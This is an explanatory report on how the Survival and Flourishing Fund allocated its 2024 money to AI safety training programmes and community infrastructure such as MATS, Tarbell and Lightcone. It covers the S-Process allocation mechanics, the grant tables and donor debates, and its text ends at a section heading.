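# The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 grants to AI safety training programmes and community infrastructure

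## How did the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide who got money in 2024?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) helps donors decide where to give money for the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. SFF, which describes itself as a "virtual fund", collects applications, runs an evaluation and recommends amounts, and a donor then makes the grants. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, set up SFF with the support of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founding engineer of Skype. Its first money, about $2 million in 2019, came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch had co-founded and Tallinn had donated to. Tallinn has remained the main donor. SFF calls the person whose money a round distributes the Funder, and the people who judge the applications Recommenders.

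Much of this money goes to AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some of it funds research or policy work, and some funds field-building, meaning the courses, camps and fellowships through which people enter AI safety jobs, and the forums, venues and reference sites that people already in those jobs share. SFF had no separate budget for field-building in 2024, so a fellowship for new researchers competed for the same money as a biosecurity lab or a think tank. SFF published the amounts it gave but not its reasons, and it listed the purpose of every grant in its main round as "general support". Its procedure is therefore most of the explanation it offers for why one group got $600,000 and another got $30,000.

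### Three channels

The largest channel in 2024 was the main grant round, which used a procedure called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process". SFF expected to distribute $19.86 million through this round, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The earlier forecast had been $5 million to $15 million. Tallinn was the only Funder.

A second channel, the Initiative Committee, took no applications. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page describes discussions between Tallinn, Critch and a second adviser, the software engineer Eric Rogstad, together with two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant. The committee approaches groups it likes, or proposes projects to them. Its 28 listed grants for 2024 total about $16.6 million. About a quarter of that went to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, but the list also includes one of the year's largest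 grants to community infrastructure, which does not appear in the S-Process results.

The remaining channel was a special round for flexible hardware-enabled governors (FlexHEGs), which are mechanisms built into AI chips to control how people can use the chips. It gave no money to training programmes. The round's entries in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list of grants total about $4.1 million, of which Tallinn gave $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute $1 million and the investor Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

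The three channels total $40.6 million, which is consistent with the $41 million listed for 2024 on SFF's homepage, in a copy that the Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. The same page listed $33 million for 2023 and $35 million for 2025, so the 2024 total was larger than either year's, but SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round alone.

### Getting into the round

Applicants to the S-Process had to submit their applications by July 1, 2024. For the first time that year, they also had to request a Speculation Grant. SFF created these grants as fast advances for groups that could not wait for a round to finish. About 40 people, whom SFF calls Speculators, each have a budget from which they can recommend such grants without a committee. These budgets totalled roughly $20 million by February 2025 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*,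 2025).

In 2024 the advance also helped determine which applications were considered. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024), an applicant needed an award from at least one Speculator by July 17 to be sure of consideration. Recommenders had to skim every application that had one and could look at the others if they wished. More than half of the Speculation Grants in the final table are for exactly $10,000 or $20,000, which is too little to rescue most organisations but enough to secure consideration. These sizes suggest that Speculators understood their new role. Applicants could still receive money without a Speculation Grant. Nine organisations in the table have none listed, and eight of them received money from the panel of Recommenders that SFF had set up to look for work on fairness.

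Speculators have a reason to predict which grants the Recommenders will rate highly in the later round. When a Speculator recommends a grant, SFF subtracts it from that person's budget, and after the round it adds back a sum that depends on how highly the Recommenders rated the grant. SFF gives the example of a Speculator with $200,000 who recommends a $50,000 grant. If the round's valuations make that grant worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best use in the round, and Tallinn decides to refill budgets at three times such values, the Speculator gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000 to recommend to applicants, none of it personal income. Speculators who agree with the Recommenders therefore gain influence over time, so their decisions about which applications enter the round are not wholly independent of the Recommenders' judgement.

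Four of the six publicly named Recommenders of 2024 also appear on SFF's February 2025 list of Speculators. When SFF scores a Recommender's speculative bets, it excludes that person's own valuations.

### The Recommenders and their three Tracks

SFF and Tallinn drew up a list of candidates and invited twelve people to be Recommenders. SFF divided the twelve into three panels, called Tracks, each with its own budget. SFF keeps Recommenders anonymous unless they choose to be named, and six did.

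| Track | Recommenders | Forecast | Recommended | Who agreed to be named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $3M–$10M | $11.78M | Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd, Deger Turan |
| Freedom | 3 | $1M–$3M | $3.29M | Nell Watson, Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Fairness | 3 | $1M–$3M | $2.26M | Irene Solaiman |
| Synthetic mean Recommender | simulated | none given | $1.69M | |

Alexander and Mowshowitz are bloggers who write at length about AI. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and Turan runs the forecasting site Metaculus. Watson is an AI ethics researcher, and Solaiman works on AI policy at the software company Hugging Face. Mowshowitz also received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn that year, through the Initiative Committee.

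The Main Track worked as earlier SFF rounds had. The Freedom Track sought work on matters such as free speech, privacy and the self-government of territories, and the Fairness Track sought work on monopolies, discrimination and whether the world's majority shares in the benefits of AI. SFF argued that political camps tend to favour either freedom or fairness, so a panel seeking consensus may neglect both. Applicants could flag themselves for either special Track, but Recommenders in all three could fund any eligible applicant, so a training programme could win money from the Freedom Track even if its work had no particular connection to freedom.

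### From opinions to dollars

Each Recommender wrote a marginal utility function for every application they evaluated, rather than voting on grants or proposing single amounts. The function describes how much good the next dollar would do, given how much money the organisation already has. It normally falls as funding increases, because a group pays for its most useful work first. The Recommenders then met, argued and revised their functions. In the previous round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), they chose which disagreements to discuss by approval voting, where each person backs as many topics as they like. They could keep changing their numbers until the end of the last meeting.

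Software used the Recommenders' functions to allocate grants. It cycled through the Recommenders, each time giving a little money to whatever that Recommender's function currently ranked highest.

A small example shows why the turns matter. Take a training programme P and a research lab L, and two Recommenders who each have $200,000 to allot. Let x be the number of thousands of dollars that an organisation has already been given. The Recommenders value the next dollar like this:

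| | Next dollar to P | Next dollar to L |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 10 − x/20 | 8 − x/20 |
| Recommender B | 2 − x/20 | 12 − x/20 |

Suppose first that A and B each work alone and count only their own gifts. A gives to the programme until its next dollar there is worth 8, which happens at $40,000, and then splits the remaining $160,000 equally between the programme and the lab. A therefore gives $120,000 to the programme and $80,000 to the lab. B values the next dollar to the lab more than the next dollar to the programme throughout, so B gives the lab all $200,000. In total, the programme gets $120,000 and the lab gets $280,000.

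Now suppose A and B take turns giving $1,000, and x counts everybody's money. A gives to the programme and B gives to the lab. By A's next turn, a further grant to either is worth slightly less to A, because both have just received money. The programme therefore keeps its two-point lead on every one of A's turns. A values the lab but gives it nothing because B is already funding it. A gives all $200,000 to the programme and B gives all $200,000 to the lab, so the programme receives $80,000 more than when the two worked alone.

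B barely values the programme, but this doesn't count against it because B has no way to vote against it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it designed the system to favour "things that at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so an applicant benefits more from one enthusiastic Recommender than from several who mildly approve. A committee that instead averaged A's and B's scores would value the first dollar at 6 for P and 10 for L, so it would give the lab $80,000 before giving the programme anything.

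As Funder, Tallinn evaluated the Recommenders the way they evaluated applicants, by writing a function for each one that set how valuable it was to defer to that person and how fast that value fell as the person directed more money. In the example, suppose the Funder trusts B more and lets B direct $300,000 and A only $100,000. A and B alternate until A's money runs out, which leaves P with $100,000. B keeps funding L until it reaches $240,000, where B's valuation falls to zero, and B would rather not spend the remaining $60,000. (The real simulator has a "hold funding" option.) The programme gets half as much as before, even though the opinions about P and L haven't changed.

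In 2024, SFF reduced the bias towards enthusiasts by adding a thirteenth, simulated participant called the synthetic mean Recommender. It used the equally weighted average of all twelve people's functions, and its recommendations came to $1.69 million, about 9% of the total. All the money recommended for three organisations, including the AI policy group The Future Society, came from this simulated participant. Presumably several people thought each of the three was fairly good, but nobody ranked them high enough to spend their own allowance on them.

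Tallinn could then make final adjustments to the amounts. The published table does not mark which ones he changed, so outsiders cannot tell how far the final grants differed from the software's output.

### Reading the published table

The results are in a table of 80 rows. Each row lists a figure for each Track, one for the synthetic mean Recommender, and the total of these four. Most totals have a second figure beside them in brackets, which is the Speculation Grant the organisation had already been awarded.

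SFF subtracted any Speculation Grant, shown in brackets, from the amount the round recommended, and recommended the difference as a further payment. If the Speculation Grant was larger, SFF recommended no further payment. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, has a total of $639,000 and a bracketed sum of $55,000, so $584,000 was still to come. AI Safety Info, a reference website, received recommendations of $20,000 from the Main Track, $4,000 from the Freedom Track and $23,000 from the synthetic mean Recommender, for a total of $47,000. A Speculator had already approved $60,000, so the site keeps that amount and gets nothing more.

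SFF gives two totals for the round because of cases like the second one. The Recommenders' figures add up to $19.01 million, of which Speculation Grants had already covered $3.99 million. The larger total, $19.86 million, also includes the $0.85 million by which some Speculation Grants exceeded the Recommenders' figures. SFF's running list generally shows the larger of the two figures for each organisation, which is why the amount for AI Safety Info differs between the two pages.

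A zero in a Track's column may mean that the Recommenders thought a group useless, or that something else ranked slightly higher at each turn. Recommender A in the example gave the lab nothing despite valuing its first dollar at 8 out of a possible 10. Disapproval is marked separately, with an asterisk for each Recommender who wanted to disown a grant publicly. Only the Charter Cities Institute has asterisks. It has two, but the Freedom Track still recommended $119,000 for it.

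The figures are also recommendations, and SFF warned that some might never become payments if Tallinn found them too slow or awkward to complete. Many of the smaller groups are not registered charities, so a registered charity has to receive the money for them, and the table names it in a separate column. For one group, the Center for Law and AI Risk, that column contains only "Pledged". SFF expected payment to take between three weeks and three months after the announcement. Tallinn also remained free to give to groups that were not recommended through the S-Process, based on what the Recommenders had found.

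No 2024 grant amount depended on the grantee raising money elsewhere. SFF introduced such conditions, called Matching Pledges, in 2025 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

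## Which training programmes and community organisations were funded, and with how much?

According to the published results of its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $2.39 million for six programmes that train people for AI safety work and three organisations that run shared infrastructure. This was 12.6% of the round's $19.01 million. MATS Research got the most of the nine, and only three organisations in the round got more. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

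| Organisation | What it does | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | Pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors | 639 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 639 |
| Tarbell Fellowship | Trains journalists to cover AI | 507 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 520 |
| Apart Research | Runs short research sprints and a fellowship | 294 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 294 |
| Center for Law and AI Risk | Draws legal scholars into work on AI risk | 62 | 52 | 0 | 20 | 134 |
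| Talos Network | Prepares people for AI policy jobs in Europe | 0 | 64 | 0 | 59 | 123 |
| Impact Academy | Runs fellowships for technical talent from many countries | 72 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |
| *All training* | | 1,574 | 119 | 4 | 85 | 1,782 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Lighthaven venue | 439 | 28 | 0 | 47 | 513.5 |
| CeSIA | French AI safety centre that works to build the field in France | 11 | 20 | 0 | 17 | 48 |
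| AI Safety Info | Reference site that answers questions about AI risk | 20 | 4 | 0 | 23 | 47 |
| *All infrastructure* | | 470 | 52 | 0 | 87 | 608.5 |

AI Safety Info kept its larger Speculation Grant of $60,000. For the other eight, the total is also the amount SFF expected them to receive.

MATS, Apart and Impact Academy, which mainly prepare people for technical research, together received about $1 million. The remaining $777,000, or 44% of the training money, went to programmes for journalists, legal scholars and future policy staff.

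The Main Track supplied $2.04 million of the $2.39 million. The nine organisations accounted for 17% of the money it recommended, compared with 5% for the Freedom Track and 0.2% for the Fairness Track, which contributed only $4,000, for Tarbell. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, may explain part of the difference. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) wrote that he strongly marked down talent funnels, partly because he expected other Recommenders to rate them highly. Talos, however, got nothing from the Main Track and $64,000 from the Freedom Track, so at least one of the Freedom Track's three Recommenders must have rated it highly.

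The synthetic mean Recommender gave MATS nothing, but its allocation took into account the money others were already giving. Once the Main Track had put in several hundred thousand dollars, the average Recommender probably saw better uses for the next thousand. Talos had no such backing from the Main Track, which helps explain why the synthetic Recommender gave it $59,000.

### Lightcone's other grant

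Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. Its best-known project is LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Lightcone describes the site as "basically dead" in 2016, and Habryka rebuilt its software the next year. In 2018 his team added the AI Alignment Forum, a part of LessWrong for technical discussion of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Lightcone also runs Lighthaven, a renovated 35,000-square-foot hotel property that hosts conferences, resident researchers and training programmes. Three MATS cohorts, with more than 100 participants in total, had used the venue by the time Lightcone wrote its fundraising page, so money for training can also pay for infrastructure.

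Of Lightcone's $513,500 in the main round, speculators had already awarded $420,000, and SFF added the remaining $93,500. None of the other eight organisations had an advance above $60,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund also lists a 2024 grant of $1,720,000 to Lightcone from the Initiative Committee, outside the main round. This is more than three times what Lightcone got in the main round, and the two grants add up to about $2.23 million. Lightcone projected a net budget of about $2.7 million for one year: $1.4 million for LessWrong and related websites, $0.9 million for Lighthaven after an expected $1.6 million in income from the venue, and $0.4 million for overheads. The 2024 grants would cover more than four fifths of a budget that size. Both were for general support, so SFF's records don't show how much went to the websites and how much to Lighthaven.

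Lightcone, one of the round's larger grantees, also helped SFF build the S-Process, the system that allocated the money. But most of what Lightcone received that year didn't come through the S-Process.

The total of about $2.6 million for SFF's 2024 entries containing Lightcone's name is too high because it includes $200,000 for prototyping hardware controls on AI chips and $170,000 for the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a separate project for which Lightcone only received the money. SFF lists the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity known for teaching reasoning skills, as the recipient of the $1.72 million for Lightcone because the Center was Lightcone's legal host before Lightcone became its own charity. SFF lists no 2024 grant for the Center's own work.

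The Initiative Committee also gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded. This grant did not come through the round in which he was a Recommender. The charity had received $12,000 through the main procedure in SFF's second round of 2023.

These two grants put infrastructure ahead of training overall. In the main round, training programmes got almost three times as much as infrastructure organisations, but with the committee's money included, infrastructure received $2.33 million and training and career advice received $1.98 million. Lightcone alone received slightly more than half of the combined $4.3 million.

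### How the share depends on definitions

The 12.6% figure excludes two regranters, which pass donations on as smaller grants. The Main Track recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and $90,000 for Manifund, and the other Tracks recommended nothing for either. Both specialise in smaller grants, often to individuals, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (Todd, 2024).

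Every year since 2023, Manifund has given selected people, called regranters, budgets to spend on AI safety projects, according to its *Regranting in 2026*. Austin Chen of Manifund, in a comment under Todd's post, compared regranters to angel investors. A regranter might fund training, such as a student's three months learning to do safety research, or other work, such as an experienced researcher's experiments. SFF's table can't show how much goes to each, because regranters choose the final recipients later. Manifund also runs a fundraising site that many small AI safety projects use, which is itself a kind of infrastructure.

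Other organisations do some training or infrastructure work alongside their main activity. FAR AI, which received $383,000, does research and also runs FAR Labs, a shared office. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with an AI fellowship, received $518,000. Longview Philanthropy advises donors and runs its own fund, so its $522,000 could arguably be counted with the regranters. Tarbell's inclusion is debatable because its programme is for journalists, and a reader who takes field-building to mean producing more safety researchers would leave it out.

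| What counts as training or infrastructure | Amount | Share of the $19.01M |
|---|---|---|
| The nine organisations without Tarbell | $1.87M | 9.8% |
| The nine organisations | $2.39M | 12.6% |
| The nine and the two regranters | $3.01M | 15.8% |
| All of these plus FAR AI, the Foundation for American Innovation and Longview | $4.43M | 23.3% |

The figure in the last row is too high, because it counts all of FAR AI's research and all of the think tank's policy work as field-building. Any share from a tenth to a sixth is defensible. Including the Initiative Committee's grants hardly changes the result, with the nine organisations and 80,000 Hours receiving about 12% of the combined total from the main round and the committee.

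### Three programmes missing from SFF's list

SFF says its table contains "most" of the round's recommendations and that it may add others later. An unsigned online spreadsheet has a longer list, which includes three small programmes for people entering the field.

| Programme | Recommended in the round | Speculation Grant | Evidence for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $12,000 (Freedom Track) | $30,000 | The camp confirms the $30,000 |
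| PIBBSS | $49,000 (Main Track) | $240,000 | Spreadsheet only |
| CEEALAR | $1,000 (Freedom Track) | $10,000 | Spreadsheet only |

Whoever made the spreadsheet had access to real data, since its Track-by-Track figures match SFF's to the nearest thousand dollars for most of the organisations that appear in both. But it doesn't look like an official document, because one column gives each organisation's topic as "guessed". It may derive from an early draft of the results. The AI Futures Project is listed as Cassandra Research, with recommendations that match SFF's exactly but a Speculation Grant of $10,000, where SFF's table has $190,000. The Center for Law and AI Risk has a Speculation Grant of $50,000, where SFF's table has $20,000. Lightcone is missing, and the totals for the whole round are higher than SFF's. The recommendation figures are therefore probably close to right, but the Speculation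 Grants, which are advances, are less certain. That uncertainty matters for these three programmes because each one's advance is larger than its recommendation, so the round itself would have added nothing.

AI Safety Camp is the best supported of the three. It is an online programme in which volunteers work on one project in a small team under a research lead for about three months, often alongside a job or a degree. *Funding case*, a fundraising appeal for the camp's eleventh edition, reports $30,000 from SFF's Speculators "but no main grant", which matches the spreadsheet. The organisers relayed two pieces of feedback, warm encouragement and a general explanation that about 100 projects had swamped SFF and that money had become tighter after Open Philanthropy, another large funder, stopped supporting the community around LessWrong.

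In the same appeal, the organisers wanted $40,000 to run an edition with 25 projects and $300,000 to run one with 40 projects and stipends. The tenth edition cost $189,000, according to AI Safety Camp, including $110,000 to pay three organisers and $76,000 for stipends. SFF's $30,000 was about a sixth of that total. The camp raised more than twice as much, $65,500, from donors on Manifund. SFF gave more to two projects that began at the camp. AGI Inherent Non-Safety got $135,000 in the 2024 round, and the AI Standards Lab got $184,000 together with a partner organisation.

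PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits people who already have research careers in other fields, from doctoral students to professors. It has supported about 50 through three-month fellowships, and estimated that each additional fellow would cost about $30,000. If SFF gave PIBBSS $240,000, the grant would pay for eight more fellows and would be larger than SFF's grant to the Center for Law and AI Risk, Talos or Impact Academy.

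CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research, is a residence in Blackpool, England. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and act on it. Residents get free or subsidised housing while they study or start projects, and typically between a third and a half of them have worked on AI safety. CEEALAR estimated that each resident costs slightly under $1,000 a month when the building is at its target occupancy, so $10,000 would house one person for about ten months. It listed SFF as a funder for 2023, but for 2024 it named two other funders and not SFF, so the $10,000 is unconfirmed.

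Adding the three recommendations would raise the training and infrastructure total by only $62,000. The advances add up to $280,000, of which $240,000 comes from a single unconfirmed entry.

### What more money would have bought

After the round, SFF simulated what would have happened if Tallinn had provided another $5 million or $10 million. It divided the extra money among the Recommenders in the proportions that Tallinn's valuations implied and let them continue down their lists. SFF published the results in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) to help other donors find groups in need of money.

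| Organisation | With $5M more | With $10M more |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | $220,000 | $440,000 |
| Tarbell Fellowship | $190,000 | $340,000 |
| Impact Academy | $0 | $110,000 |
| Center for Law and AI Risk | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (regranter) | $280,000 | $550,000 |

Most rows in SFF's list name only the charity that would receive the money. Tarbell shares its receiving charity with several other projects, but its row is easy to identify because the list follows the same alphabetical order as the main table. A further $40,000 in the $10 million scenario is for either AI Safety Info or AI Safety Camp. The order doesn't show which, because the two share a receiving charity and are next to each other alphabetically.

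MATS would have received 4.4% of the extra money in both scenarios, compared with 3.4% of the actual round. Its backers evidently thought it could make good use of more than the $639,000 it received.

Lightcone, Apart, Talos, CeSIA and Manifund are not on the list, but they may still have received money in the simulation. SFF listed an organisation only if its extra amount was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of its original request. A large organisation could therefore be left out with an extra $90,000, while a small one, the Center for Law and AI Risk, was listed with $20,000. The listed amounts total only about $2.9 million of the $5 million and $8.1 million of the $10 million, so the threshold may have kept a good deal of money off the list.

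Todd warned that the list "isn't super reliable", because the Recommenders had put less thought into grants at that margin. He still suggested that donors consider Lightcone, and wrote in December 2024 that it faced a major funding shortfall.

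## Why pay for training and shared infrastructure instead of research?

Two Recommenders published their views on this question in 2024, in advice to outside donors. Both believed that good AI safety groups were short of funds. Todd, from the Main Track, thought more fellowships would be a reasonable use of money, but Mowshowitz, from the Freedom Track, put training near the bottom of his priorities.

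### The largest donor's withdrawal

According to Todd, more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, advises the foundation on grants. By late 2024, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work. Among them, Todd lists Republican-leaning think tanks, outreach to high-school students, work on digital sentience, and the rationality community, a network centred on LessWrong whose members study how to reason better and often worry about AI.

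Todd guessed that the groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund, or would fund only in part, had access to about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in the SFF round these groups faced a funding bar, the minimum good per dollar expected of a project for it to get a grant, that was 1.5 to 3 times higher. Suppose the bar is 10 units of good per $1,000 for groups that Good Ventures supports and 20 for the rest. A fellowship that Good Ventures supports would get a grant at 11 units, while a forum it doesn't support would miss out at 18. A new donor would then do more good by giving to the forum.

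This argument holds only if Good Ventures left for reasons other than the quality of the groups. Mowshowitz (2024) warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post* that the obvious opportunities still open to a donor tend to be ones that other funders have considered and passed over, so it helps to know why. He and Lightcone both wrote that Open Philanthropy's staff rated Lightcone well but could no longer get it funded. Lightcone said this was because Open Philanthropy wanted to avoid harming Moskovitz's reputation. Neither source is neutral, since Lightcone was asking for money and Mowshowitz is on the board of the charity that used to host it.

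Todd's argument also isn't specific to infrastructure. His list of groups that had lost Good Ventures' support includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for research. And it barely applies to MATS. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 for the programme in May 2024, according to its *AI Safety Support* grant page (2024), after $732,631 the previous November. Open Philanthropy supplied 79% of the combined total of the May grants and SFF's $639,000. Todd thought it unhealthy for groups to get so much from one donor, and he argued that people who broaden the base can do somewhat more good than Good Ventures itself. That is a much weaker reason to give to MATS than a bar three times higher would be.

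The case for MATS therefore depends mainly on whether the field needs more people. Todd said MATS had a strong track record but expected each additional fellow to add less than the last.

### Does the field need more people?

Mowshowitz questioned the value of training more people when so many of the good organisations they might work for already lacked money. He thought there was enough talent but "a shortage of ability to put that talent to good use". The exception was leaders and managers, who he thought were scarce almost everywhere.

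He had taken a different view in 2021, when he first served as a Recommender. He had more money than excellent projects to fund, and he gave a grant to a talent programme in India. By 2024 there were more than twice as many applications, and nearly all the applicants wanted to expand. His scepticism about training was based on the balance between money and projects in 2024, so more money could change it.

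He ruled out regranters for a similar reason. He could fund strong applicants directly, and he had no reason to think an intermediary would choose better. But he considered regranters a sensible option for outside donors with little time to investigate.

MATS collected some evidence on demand for staff by interviewing 31 researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others in the winter and spring of 2024. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* sorts researchers into "Iterators", who are good at running experiments, "Connectors", who link experiments to theory, and "Amplifiers", who are best at managing and communicating. Most organisations wanted Iterators, and the safety teams at large AI companies had a backlog of experiments for them to run. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, and those with fewer than 10 were generally short of money.

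A co-author of the report added in a comment that each of the interviewees' research agendas could probably absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The co-author estimated that each manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators.

Employers did want more researchers, which counts against Mowshowitz, but a lack of managers limited how many they could take, as he had said. MATS's interviews with employers are weaker evidence about money, because MATS was asking about people like its own graduates and employers can want researchers they can't afford to hire.

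### How the grants compare with the two Recommenders' views

The Main Track gave MATS $639,000 and the Freedom Track gave it nothing, as a reader of Todd and Mowshowitz might expect. The Freedom Track did give $64,000 to Talos and $52,000 to the Center for Law and AI Risk, but both grants fit exceptions Mowshowitz had made. He was keener on training that gets people into government, and Talos was trying to place its fellows in bodies such as the European Commission. The Center for Law and AI Risk pays small stipends to academics whose universities already cover most of their costs. Mowshowitz liked this because the academics can keep working on AI without needing much money from AI safety donors.

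He gave his highest confidence rating to the Center and to AI Safety Camp, which he said he would choose first if he were going to fund training. He gave Talos and MATS the middle rating. He thought MATS was very good at what it did, and his only doubt was whether donors should want more of it.

SFF publishes only a combined figure for each Track's members, so we can't tell whether Mowshowitz directed any money to Talos or the Center. Watson or the anonymous third member could have directed the whole $64,000. Todd was one of six people on the Main Track, so MATS could have received its $639,000 without his support.

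A panel's total can be misleading when a member is recused, as may have happened with Lightcone. Mowshowitz strongly recommended Lightcone to donors, but he disclosed a conflict of interest because, besides his board seat, he publishes on LessWrong and has known the staff for years. Lightcone says SFF is strict about recusals, so the Freedom Track's $28,000 for Lightcone probably came from the other two members and didn't reflect his high opinion.

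The grants are even weaker evidence of Tallinn's own view of training. He publishes a list of philanthropic priorities, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tells its assessors to treat Funders' priorities as a guide they may depart from. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created SFF largely to hand these decisions to others, so that people he met would have less reason to pitch to him. Tallinn decides how much weight each Recommender gets, but a grant to a training programme needn't mean that he ranks training highly.

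### Lightcone's appeal for $3 million

Lightcone lost Good Ventures' funding in stages. After an earlier grant in September 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.96 million over two years: $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Good Ventures later stopped accepting any recommendation to fund Lightcone, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, an appeal Habryka wrote in late 2024.

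Another large donor had been the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX's bankruptcy estate sued Lightcone to get the money back. Lightcone paid the estate about half of what the Future Fund had given it, and spent a further 15% on legal fees. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, SFF's parent organisation, provided $1.7 million for the settlement as an advance. Tallinn would pay only half of the next $2.58 million that SFF recommended for Lightcone, withholding $1.29 million before resuming full payments.

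This probably explains the $1.72 million grant to Lightcone from SFF's Initiative Committee in 2024. The amount is almost the same, the Corporation handles the committee's payments, and the listed recipient was Lightcone's former legal host. SFF labels the grant "general support", so the connection isn't certain. But if it is the same money, it went to FTX's creditors and didn't cover any running costs for LessWrong or Lighthaven. Without it, infrastructure would also lose its lead over training in SFF's 2024 totals.

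Lightcone was left with the $513,500 from the main round, or about $257,000 if Tallinn was already withholding half. In the S-Process, which Lightcone helped build, about half of SFF's Recommenders have historically had to recuse themselves from funding Lightcone because they were friends with its staff.

Habryka estimated that income had fallen to one sixth of its old level. He counted the three big funders of 2022 as equal, and two had gone while the third had halved its payments. He called the estimate extremely rough, and it leaves out individual donors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb each gave $1 million in 2023. Scott Alexander, who became a Main Track Recommender the next year, gave $100,000. Lightcone had meanwhile cut its annual spending from $8 million to $3 million.

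In the appeal, Lightcone asked for about $3 million to cover the next 12 months. It had about $200,000 in the bank at the time. The need was unusually large because Lightcone had postponed a $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven's mortgage, so two such payments fell within the period.

Habryka's best evidence that the money was well spent came from a 2020 Open Philanthropy survey. Open Philanthropy asked people whose work it valued what had helped them get into that work or do it better, and compared the answers with what each organisation cost. LessWrong cost $46 per point of weighted impact, 80,000 Hours $88 and the Center for Applied Rationality $273. Only SPARC, a programme run mostly by volunteers, cost less per point than LessWrong, at $9.

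Habryka used a second survey in 2023 to calculate 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone, 6.4 for 80,000 Hours and 5 for university groups. The differences are too small to mean much, because Open Philanthropy had rounded the numbers of mentions to the nearest five, and Habryka called the calculation an abuse of numbers. The surveys mostly measure how well Lightcone recruits and helps people, so they are evidence of the forum's value as a kind of training programme. A donor who doubts that the field needs more people should discount them.

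Habryka estimated Lighthaven's value from the prices it charged. Lightcone asked many event organisers for the most they would pay, then charged them the midpoint between that figure and the extra cost of hosting the event. On average, the organisers' maximum was about twice the cost. At that ratio, an event that cost $10,000 to host was worth $20,000 to its organiser, who paid $15,000, so each dollar of revenue represented $1.33 of value. With expected revenue of $2.8 million, Lighthaven's value came to about $3.7 million a year. Organisers had a reason to understate their maximum, which would make the estimate too low. But the estimate covers only what Lighthaven is worth to the people who hold events there, and the wider benefit depends on how much good the events do.

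The venue lost about $800,000 in 2024 after paying interest, and Habryka expected it to break even in 2025.

### Doubts about Lightcone

Some readers of the appeal questioned what an extra dollar would achieve. One called LessWrong a clear success but worried that its new features might do more harm than good, and asked whether donors could pay for the website and the venue separately. Another gave $3,000 but wrote that money beyond the $3 million was probably worth less than other opportunities.

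Habryka replied that the first version of LessWrong had decayed because nobody was developing it, and that it had missed the shift to mobile phones. He thought the current site would die slowly within three or four years if development slowed considerably. He also said that donors couldn't fund the projects separately. Mortgage payments made up $2 million of the coming year's $3 million in expenses, and missing them would bring Lightcone close to bankruptcy. Even deep staff cuts would reduce spending by only about 20%. The exchange made the reader more optimistic about the website, but Habryka's answer also meant that a donor who cared only about LessWrong would largely be paying for a hotel.

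Mowshowitz argued that closing LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum or Lighthaven would be a serious and avoidable mistake, because running them costs far less than people had already spent creating them. That past spending justifies keeping them open only if somebody would otherwise have to rebuild them.

A year later, shortly before Lightcone Infrastructure appealed for about $2 million more, former donor Mikhail Samin (2025) made a broader case against it in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*. He argued that running a website shouldn't cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Habryka answered that even a skeleton crew would cost at least $300,000 a year, and that LessWrong now accounted for most of Lightcone's spending because the other projects came closer to paying for themselves. His estimate gives a minimum, but it doesn't show that the site needs the much larger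 sum Lightcone spends on it.

Samin also accused Habryka of being unsafe to confide in. Samin had told him about a third party's plans and then asked him to use the information only to cooperate with that party, and Habryka refused. Habryka replied that he almost always respects it when someone tells him afterwards that information is sensitive, but that nobody should assume he will promise secrecy for something he has already heard. He added that Samin had asked for much more than secrecy, and that many of the post's claims were false. LessWrong's users voted the post down to a score of −60, although they are not a neutral audience for a post about LessWrong's funding.

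### Helping the AI companies

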